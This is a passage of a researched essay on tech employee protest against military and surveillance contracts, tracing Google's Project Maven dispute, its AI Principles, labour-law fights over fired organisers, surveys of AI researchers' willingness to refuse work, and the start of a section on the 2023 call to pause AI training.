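Opponents replied in a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced the text, which opens with the statement that "Google should not be in the business of war". The signers granted that Greene had ruled out a few direct uses, but pointed out that once the military had the technology, it could easily put it to those uses. They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

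Much of the petition appealed to the company's interests. The signers predicted that Maven would permanently damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not justify Google's, because Google had a different history and billions of people trusted it with their data.

About 3,000 employees had signed by early April, when the New York Times published the letter. Greene held a staff meeting the following week. Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, relayed accounts that Greene regretted signing the contract before the company had ethical guidelines and promised to take on no more such work until it did. She and other employees later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. The company kept the contract, however, and did not publish the promised guidelines for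 another two months.

By mid-May there were nearly 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Those leaving gave their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could kill someone. Others said executives had stopped listening, or mentioned unrelated grievances, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One said they could no longer in good faith recommend joining the company, and had then wondered why they were still there.

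These employees first protested from within the company, which Hirschman called voice, and then resigned, which he called exit, when protest seemed to be failing. Resigning was stronger evidence of their commitment than signing the letter had been, because it meant giving up their jobs.

Academics outside Google supported the protest. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and others wrote an open letter calling on Google to leave Maven and back a treaty against autonomous weapons. More than 90 researchers had signed it when it appeared in May, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The total later passed 1,000, as Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). The academics also asked Google not to put the personal data it collected to military use, which went beyond the employees' two demands.

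The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, so employees could compare them with what Greene had told them. The next morning Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced Gizmodo's account of the reasons she gave at the meeting. She said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

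### Why Google gave way

The protest was very probably the main cause of Google's decision to end its work on Maven. Greene said that Google had always described Maven as an 18-month contract, which might suggest that it would have lapsed anyway, but her sales team had expected the work to grow. She had also defended the project to staff for three months, and she named the backlash as a reason for ending it. Microsoft and Amazon, which faced less pressure from their employees over Maven, later took on related work.

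It is harder to say which part of the protest mattered most. In the employer's inequality, n × q × r + h + b > v, the number of objectors n was about 4,000. Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* gives the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as 70,000, so roughly 6% objected. About a dozen had resigned. The other figures have to be assumed. If each departure cost Google $400,000 and a fifth of its Maven revenue was profit, a dozen departures would have cost $4.8 million, while the $15 million contract would have earned $3 million. On these assumptions, the contract was not worth keeping for its profit alone.

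The follow-on work was worth much more. If Google had received the full $250 million a year for five years, at the same profit margin, v would have been $250 million, and 625 people would have had to leave before the cost of replacing them exceeded that value. That is about 16% of the signers and about fifty times the number who had resigned. If Google had received half of the programme's spending, roughly its share of the first deal, v would have been $125 million and the break-even point 313 departures.

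Managers may have feared that many resignations, but damage to hiring and reputation (h and b) probably made up much of the difference. If they expected 3% of the signers to leave, which is again an assumption, replacing those 120 people would have cost $48 million. In the cheaper case, the other damage would have had to exceed $77 million. Li had warned of this kind of harm in 2017, the petitioners had predicted it, and Greene blamed it for the decision.

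The protest also reduced the value of the future contracts to Google by making it a less attractive supplier. In April a senior defence official called the company's internal divisions "baggage", according to a report in the trade publication Defense One that BNN Bloomberg repeated. If customers doubted that Google's staff would do the work, the company had less to lose by giving in to the protesters.

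Google also limited what it lost by conceding. Cancelling at once would have forfeited part of the fee and broken an agreement with the Pentagon. By letting the contract expire, the company could collect the whole $15 million and give up only later work, which it might not have won. It could also still bid for JEDI, which these calculations leave out.

### What the employees won

The employees' first demand was that Google cancel Maven immediately, but its engineers were to continue for another nine months. In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work but run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. That company would not use Google's AI services, and Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement, according to an email that The Intercept obtained.

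The employees got a published policy on their second demand, but it was narrower than the one they had asked for. Pichai announced Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies meant or used mainly to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

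These terms left much open to interpretation. The petitioners wanted a ban on all warfare technology, which would have covered Maven. Under the principles, an executive could argue that Maven's main purpose was to sort images, and that any injury came only after people had made further decisions. The principles banned surveillance only if it violated accepted norms, and governments disagree about what those are. Walker's email shows that Google's reviewers read the principles as allowing its servers to support Maven.

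SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that when Pichai published the principles, he said Google would continue to work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles gave employees no formal part in deciding how the company applied them. The petition's organisers had warned against this in an email to the signers, which celebrated Greene's announcement but added that employees must not be "cut out of the process".

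The protest had another apparent success in October, when Google decided not to bid for JEDI. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reports that the company gave two reasons. It was not sure that the work would be consistent with its AI Principles, and it disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the entire contract to one supplier. Google and other potential bidders had wanted the contract divided.

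The first reason suggests that the principles influenced a decision about a very large contract only four months after Google adopted them. But Google was unlikely to win the contract even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the older systems that government agencies use. A company in that position loses little by withdrawing and can gain some credit with its staff by citing its principles. Both motives may have been real, and nothing in the public record shows how much each counted.

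The Pentagon awarded JEDI, the single contract that Google had refused to seek, to Microsoft in 2019, but scrapped it in July 2021 after years of disputes. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that officials planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon. Google's absence therefore did not leave the Pentagon without cloud computing.

### Maven without Google

More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's part of Maven after the announcement, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Technology companies took some of it. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began related work in 2019 under contracts worth $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 under contracts worth $20 million. Together, these contracts were worth more than three times what Google had expected from its first contract.

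Palantir, a data-analysis company that the petitioners had named as an example of what Google should not become, benefited most from Google's withdrawal. It joined Maven shortly afterwards and has been the programme's primary industrial partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, combines images with many other kinds of intelligence on one map.

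The new system lets users choose and order strikes, as well as labelling objects for an analyst. In a public demonstration that CSIS describes, a user selects a target that the AI has detected and compares the aircraft or weapons available to strike it by distance, time and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. People still check the AI's labels and give the order. Palantir's platform is a different product from the one Google's engineers worked on, but the programme has developed much as the petitioners feared when they rejected Greene's assurance about launching weapons.

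Maven also became very large. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The new ceiling is more than 80 times the value of Google's $15 million contract, but the contracts cover different work, and the government may spend less than the ceiling.

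The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026, and over 100,000 by that September. Pentagon officials gave the last two figures at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). One of the officials, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon has since moved to make the system a permanent programme with its own budget line. NATO has bought a version, and Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

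Over the long run, other firms almost completely replaced Google on Maven. Google's departure may have delayed the programme or made it worse for a time, but there is no good public measure of either. The employees controlled whether Google took part, but not the other things the programme needed. Other firms had competed for the original contract, and the Pentagon had money and a strong reason to continue.

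### The objection from the defence side

Defence officials thought that the protest had put soldiers at risk. Chris Lynch, a former technology entrepreneur who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued that armed forces would use AI whatever Google decided. He told the Center for Public Integrity that if the best engineers refused to help, the Pentagon would hire less capable people to build a less capable product, and their mistakes could endanger American troops. By the same reasoning, a weaker system might endanger civilians near a target by mistaking them for fighters.

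General Joe Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work for the American military. This criticism could be applied to Google in 2018 because it had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China. The comparison shows some inconsistency in executives' decisions, but it is a weaker argument against the protesters, who had not set the company's China policy.

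The petitioners replied mainly that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, so the possibility that someone else would do the work did not make it acceptable for Google's employees to do it. They also made the practical argument that Google would have little control over the software after delivery, and that good engineering would not ensure that commanders used it well. A more accurate system could reduce mistakes in each strike while making many more strikes possible.

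The academics answered the appeal to national security by pointing out that Google held personal data about people all over the world. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) quotes them describing contracts like Maven as signs of a "dangerous alliance" between the technology industry and a single country's military. Google users in Pakistan or Yemen could not vote in American elections and had no say in what the Pentagon did.

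Lynch's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the protest was pointless. If other firms could do the work equally well, Google's withdrawal did little harm to national security. If they could not, the withdrawal did the Pentagon some harm, and the protesters had more influence than Maven's later growth suggests. Perhaps the Pentagon did lose expertise in 2018, but the loss mattered less as other companies caught up.

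Some evidence also suggests that the protest strengthened oversight in the short term. An internal Pentagon memo of June 2018 warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared" into a contest over public opinion and might lose the experts it needed. Officials then asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included technology executives, to develop ethical principles for military AI. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, said the board was looking for critics of military AI and the department had to be willing to accept some constraints.

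The dispute even halted, at least temporarily, a Trump administration discussion about making clear to weapons engineers that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomy. These gains were modest, and the officials involved were also trying to improve the military's image. Marcuse did not expect the review to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons, but he acknowledged that American experts "have to choose to work with us", which gave the employees their influence.

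### The end of Google's promise on weapons

On 4 February 2025 Google edited its AI Principles to remove the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included promises about weapons and surveillance for six years and eight months. According to Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, those promises were still on Google's website the previous Thursday.

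Google explained the revision in *Responsible AI*, a post on its blog. It said that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and international bodies had meanwhile published their own standards. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post did not mention the promises that Google was removing. Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post.

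Competition between states is a serious reason for a company to reconsider defence work, particularly if its executives believe authoritarian governments will build military AI regardless. It explains much less about why Google dropped its promise not to work on surveillance that violates accepted norms. In the revised policy, Google says it will stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. Google's managers now judge each case, whereas the old list ruled out some kinds of work in advance. Human Rights Watch called the change "stark" in a statement that Data Center Dynamics quoted.

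The employees had asked in 2018 for a policy that would apply forever. Google gave them one that it could change by itself, with no contract, regulator or staff vote to prevent it, and a later copy of the principles included a warning that the list "may evolve". The principles may still have kept Google out of some weapons work while they lasted, and the company withdrew from a drone-swarm contest in 2026 even without them. By that spring, however, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter from nearly 600 employees, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

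## What companies and researchers learned about employee power after 2018

Google could resist its staff's objections in 2026 partly because it had made protest harder to organise since Maven, by closing internal forums where employees had coordinated and firing some of the organisers. Meanwhile, academics counted protests across the industry and asked AI specialists which projects they would refuse. Their work gives some evidence of how much power employees have and where it comes from.

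### Where the power came from

About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, but nine engineers may have worried Google's managers as much. To compete for secret government work, Google needed an "air gap", which physically separates machines holding government data from all others. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the engineers assigned to build it refused, and that colleagues came to call them the Group of Nine. Managers did not want to alienate or bypass such influential people, and without the air gap Google would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. In the employer's inequality, n was only nine, but r, the cost of replacing each person, was very high.

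Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that a shortage of skilled people explained much of what AI researchers had achieved through activism. Estimates of the number of people with the right skills ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2019, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Belfield also credited the researchers' shared culture, since they attended the same few conferences and held similar views about their responsibilities.

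Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements discouraged people from speaking publicly even after they left. Universities were training more AI specialists, which would reduce specialists' bargaining power unless demand for them grew as fast. Newcomers might not share the convictions of the small community that had opposed Maven.

Boag and colleagues objected that Belfield had examined only a handful of famous campaigns, which could not show why some campaigns succeed and others fail. They preferred a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey, that workers need more power to win concessions that cost the employer more. The rule is close to Luders's argument about concession costs and fits what happened at Google in November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced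 arbitration for full-time staff, who could now take disputes to court instead of settling them privately. That concession probably cost Google far less than giving up a line of business would have.

### Closed forums and the dismissals of 2019

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google "very much started to crack down on internal communication" afterwards. It shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had first learned of Maven from a mailing list, so the closures removed a source of news and a means of collecting signatures. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the company's new Pentagon agreement because managers had never clearly told them.

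Executives presented the stricter rules as long-standing. In late 2019 Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, wrote in an internal newsletter that the policies he described dated from "the early days of Google". Several long-serving employees replied on message boards that they remembered things differently, as Fortune (2019) reported.

By then Google had begun dismissing organisers. Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers had urged colleagues to oppose any contract with US Customs and Border Protection. In November 2019 Google fired all three, along with Laurence Berland, another activist, for what it called "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies". It also fired Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message telling colleagues that they had a right to organise. The message appeared when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, an anti-union consultancy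 that Google had hired.

In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on organising, issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on several workers and then fired Berland and Spiers (Fortune, 2020). Officials appointed under President Trump had dismissed the other three claims, but the board revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland settled privately in July 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and the remaining claims went to trial the following month.

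The trial exposed Project Vivian, a campaign Google ran between 2018 and 2020. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* quotes Google's director of employment law, who said its purpose was to "convince [employees] that unions suck". A judge ordered Google to hand over documents about its work with IRI. Google settled in March 2022, before the documents became public and before Walker had to testify. None of the four remaining dismissed workers got their jobs back.

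Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, considered the settlement a triumph, and Spiers thought it was about the best the labour board could deliver. But Spiers had wanted to return to work, and during the two years of litigation she had watched the people she organised with leave Google one by one. "This is not what worker power looks like," she said. Google paid an undisclosed sum and suffered some embarrassment, and in return the organisers were gone for good. The law does little to deter managers who expect that result.

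### Nimbus and the limits of labour law

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days and more soon afterwards. In 2018 it had responded to objections to Maven by holding staff meetings and debates.

Managers may also have had less freedom to give in to protests. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) lists ways companies have adapted, including contract clauses that prevent cancellation because of worker pressure. A company that had already signed such a contract would have to break it to meet protesters' demands.

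At the end of April the dismissed workers filed a charge with the labour board, seeking reinstatement and back pay. Their case depends on whether US law protects employees who protest about what their company makes or whom it sells to, a question the 2022 settlement had left open.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors, a category that can include senior researchers who manage teams. The Act clearly protects engineers who petition for higher pay, but engineers who petition against a military contract have to show that the contract relates to their interests as employees.

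Two Supreme Court decisions help define which employee protests the National Labor Relations Act protects. In 1953 the court upheld a broadcaster's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its television programmes without mentioning their labour dispute with the company. In 1978 it protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a proposed change to a state constitution, but added that some causes are too remotely connected to employees' interests for the Act to apply.

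During the 2021 trial, a lawyer for Google argued that employees had no right to protest against the company's clients. The acting head of the labour board had said that Google "arguably violated" the law by firing three people over their activism against the border agency, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law. The case was settled without a ruling.

The Nimbus workers said they had been discussing their working conditions, which include building software that Google sells to governments (The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024)). This argument has some merit, because an engineer who joined Google to improve its search engine has a different job if the same code helps an army. But almost any business decision changes somebody's work, so a labor board that fully accepted the argument would protect protests against nearly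 everything a company does. Workers who demand a right to refuse particular assignments, or to know what their code is for, probably have a better claim than those who only demand that the company drop a customer.

Legal protection for a protest depends on its method as well as its subject. The complaint, quoted by CNN (2024), described the protest as "peaceful, non-disruptive", which matters legally because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers may dismiss strikers who seize the workplace. A sit-in puts more pressure on managers than a petition does, but also gives them a stronger legal defence for firing people. Separate whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but do not generally cover objections to a lawful contract.

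Even a good legal claim does little for employees if nobody enforces it. In February 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board dropped its case over engineers whom SpaceX had fired after they took part in a letter critical of Elon Musk. In August 2025 an appeals court had found that the board's structure was probably unlawful and blocked it from pursuing SpaceX, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*. The board also gave up its oversight of the company. The law covering workers under the National Mediation Board, which handles railways and airlines, lacks equivalent protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX*.

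Ordinary union disputes can also take years. In April 2026 the labour board ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain with a union of writers and design analysts, whom it employed through the contractor Accenture. An official had certified their union election in 2023, and the new ruling allowed Google to continue the dispute in court (Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026)). The workers still had no contract after three years, even though they had the clearest kind of claim the Act recognises.

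### DeepMind and Microsoft

DeepMind employees tried a quieter approach in May 2024, when nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed an internal letter urging its leaders to end contracts with military organisations. Time magazine reported the letter that August. The signers wanted the company to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes or surveillance, so the signers were asking Google to keep its word. By August the company had met none of their demands, and six months later it removed the pledge on weapons from its AI Principles.

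The letter carried little threat. The signers said that military work would harm DeepMind's reputation, but they did not collectively promise to resign or refuse assignments. Google's cloud division, which was separate from DeepMind, held the contracts, so most of the signers could not have stopped the military work by stopping their own work.

Microsoft's employees got a more substantial result. On 25 September 2025, after staff had campaigned against its Israeli contracts for more than a year, the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Joe Lopez, an engineer, interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech the same month. Microsoft fired several of the protesters.

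The evidence had changed in between. On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered an outside review within about ten days. In September its president, Brad Smith, said that the review had found support for parts of the Guardian's account and that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting.

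The press reports were therefore the immediate cause. Microsoft had not acted in response to a year of protest, but did so seven weeks after publication. Employees probably contributed more than this timing suggests, because the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. The protests also made it harder for executives to wait for public attention to fade. In late August some protesters occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft fired several employees over the demonstrations but continued the review.

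Microsoft gave up little with this concession. It could say that one customer had broken its terms of service, and it kept its other work for the Israeli military. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon. If that is right, the surveillance system continued elsewhere after Microsoft stopped hosting it.

Facial recognition followed a similar pattern, with a longer delay. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police forces. Amazon did not suspend police use until June 2020, at first for one year and later indefinitely. By then researchers had shown that such systems performed worse on women and people with dark skin, civil-rights groups had campaigned for years, and tens of millions of people had protested after the police murder of George Floyd. IBM and Microsoft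 also suspended sales, so police forces could not simply switch to another large supplier. Boag and colleagues give the outside researchers and campaigners much of the credit, and the two-year gap suggests the employees' letter alone would not have been enough.

### What employees do, and how often

Most employee protests in the technology industry are not about weapons or surveillance. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers from the 1980s to March 2025, read 1,201 articles in full, and identified 153 separate actions. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, with 43 actions. Palestine and war together accounted for 22, or 14% of the total.

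The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may explain the decline, but warns that newspapers may have lost interest. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reports that Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests across the industry, also recorded fewer in 2021, which its organisers attributed to workers turning to different kinds of action.

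In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) present statistical evidence that protest over social issues at a company made organising over pay and conditions there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that the first protests build solidarity among participants and bring them into conflict with management. If they are right, even a failed petition against a contract can leave a group of employees who know how to organise. Those employees may also have less time for the original cause if they turn to protecting their own jobs.

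Employees rely heavily on the easiest methods. Boag and colleagues classified 150 ethics-related actions up to 2021, of which 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. In Abdalla's count, petitions and similar internal protests made up 22% of actions, and anonymous leaks another 22%.

Abdalla also asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees with experience of protest to compare 37 possible actions by risk and impact. They tended to rate riskier actions as more effective, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated leaking highly, and thought it both riskier and more effective when the leaker was named. This is consistent with the idea of a costly signal, but only five people completed the full exercise, and their ratings were opinions about what would work rather than measured outcomes.

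Abdalla uses these results to argue for a "radical flank", a more confrontational group that makes moderate colleagues seem reasonable to deal with. The Nimbus case suggests that this strategy is vulnerable, because it depends on the confrontational employees staying at the company, and Google responded to the sit-ins by removing those most willing to take risks.

### What AI specialists say they would refuse

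Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence on researchers' attitudes. In autumn 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of those they asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

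Respondents who opposed a kind of work also said what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those willing to resign or threaten to made up 31% of all the researchers asked. Another question concerned Google's departure from Maven, which 59% supported and 9% opposed.

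The survey also asked how far people trusted the American military to handle AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, AI researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Generals and legislators who cite public support for military AI are therefore citing people who trust the military much more than AI researchers do.

A survey of AI professionals at American companies found milder views. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

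Their experiment helps to reconcile the two surveys. Each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. The groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference was statistically significant. Many AI specialists seem to object to particular uses rather than to the armed forces as a customer.

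A larger survey by the RAND Corporation in 2021 had similar results. CSET later compared the two surveys and noted that most of RAND's 1,178 respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, though 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision.

Managers can use this pattern, because a contract described as cloud storage or office software will meet less resistance than an announced weapons project, even if the customer later uses the service to choose targets. General-purpose models make it even harder to separate civilian from military work, because a single agreement can cover payroll, translation and military planning.

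None of these surveys is very representative. The response rates were 17% for the researchers, 4% for CSET's professionals and about 1% for RAND's, and people with strong views may have been more or less likely than others to answer. The researchers who replied to Zhang and colleagues were also more likely to be academics than those who did not. Academics can promise to resign over a weapons project with little risk of having to do so, because their universities are unlikely to start one.

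### Stated refusals and actual jobs

The larger problem is that all three surveys recorded what people said rather than what they did. In its comparison, CSET treats its question about willingness to work on a project as a measure of behaviour, but people who agree to a hypothetical project are only stating an intention.

The limited evidence suggests that far fewer people resign than say they would. During the Maven protest about a dozen people resigned, or 0.3% of the 4,000 who signed the petition, whereas 31% in the survey said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons. The comparison is rough, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and Google gave way before it was clear how many more would resign. Still, a manager who used the survey figure as a forecast would probably have overestimated q many times over.

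Employment histories also suggest that objections do not keep many people away from defence contractors. Just over half of CSET's respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and about a quarter had worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project. Some may have joined before the contracts existed, or without knowing about them. A small British survey that Belfield cites found more evidence of people leaving. In that survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But these figures rely on people's later accounts of their own motives, and those who left for several reasons may remember the most honourable one.

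The damage to recruitment that Google's managers feared in 2018 is plausible but remains unmeasured. A proper test would compare how many candidates turned down a company's job offers before and after it announced a military contract, and where those candidates went instead. Companies have these figures but seldom publish them.

Most employees have meanwhile lost bargaining power. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American organisers from 28 workplaces, most of whom had been involved in union campaigns. One said a round of layoffs had left colleagues afraid that they would be laid off next if they organised. At another company, managers shut down the internal chat system for several weeks, so organisers could not tell who still worked there. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer, risked having to leave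 the country if they lost their jobs.

Several of the interviewees, including engineers, had been out of work, some for well over a year. The sample consists of people who chose to organise and often met resistance, so it may exaggerate how common retaliation is. But their experience casts doubt on Belfield's 2020 assumption that skilled technology workers can easily leave for a similar job.

High pay can both strengthen and weaken employees' power. An engineer with large savings can afford to resign on principle, and an employer that pays so much usually has trouble finding replacements. But the same engineer may forfeit shares worth more than a year's salary by leaving early. Companies can also pay opponents to leave. Two of Sum and colleagues' interviewees saw their union dissolve after management offered every employee a payment to leave and most accepted.

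Automation may reduce employees' power further. Laura Nolan said that companies wanted to redirect money into AI and believed it might replace engineers. Suppose that as AI systems write more of a company's code, the cost of replacing an engineer falls from $400,000 to $200,000. In the hypothetical petition against a $30 million contract, the break-even point would double from 60 departures to 120. For a $300 million contract, it would rise from 735 to 1,470, more than the 1,000 people who signed. The company could then lose every signer and still gain from the contract, unless the damage to hiring and reputation also grew.

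This reasoning applies best to engineers whose work AI can do. The few people who know how to train the most capable models may become more valuable as the systems they build replace others, and a refusal by nine of them could matter more than a refusal by nine engineers did in 2018. But they would have to be willing to refuse, and they are among the people with the most money at stake in the company's success. Other employees' aims have become more modest. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan in 2026 hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to make the company at least more open about its military contracts.

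## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

Most of the employees who protested at Google, Amazon and Microsoft wanted their companies to drop particular customers or products. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letters and the pledge on autonomous weapons, released an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of ever more powerful models, a more central part of their business. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company announced a pause.

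### The demand and how it spread

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 less than a month earlier. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

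The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and for outside auditors to check that companies followed them. The protocols should ensure that systems meeting them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also asked for lasting measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all this would take longer than six months.

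GPT-4 was a practical threshold because only a few companies could train anything stronger, so the pause would not have affected nearly all AI research or any product already on the market. The signers also argued that it was time for two measures OpenAI had said might be important "at some point": independent review before training new systems, and a limit on how fast the most advanced developers increased their computing power.

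The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other signers saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute planned to keep it under embargo for some days after that, but somebody shared it on social media early. People then maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

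Before the official release, Pirate Wires found Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the top of the list of signatories. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that other false entries included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute then began to verify each new signer.

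Altman's signature would have been the most valuable had it been genuine, because he would have been asking his own company to stop. The best-known genuine signers were Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, none of whom ran a company that could train a model stronger than GPT-4.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers.

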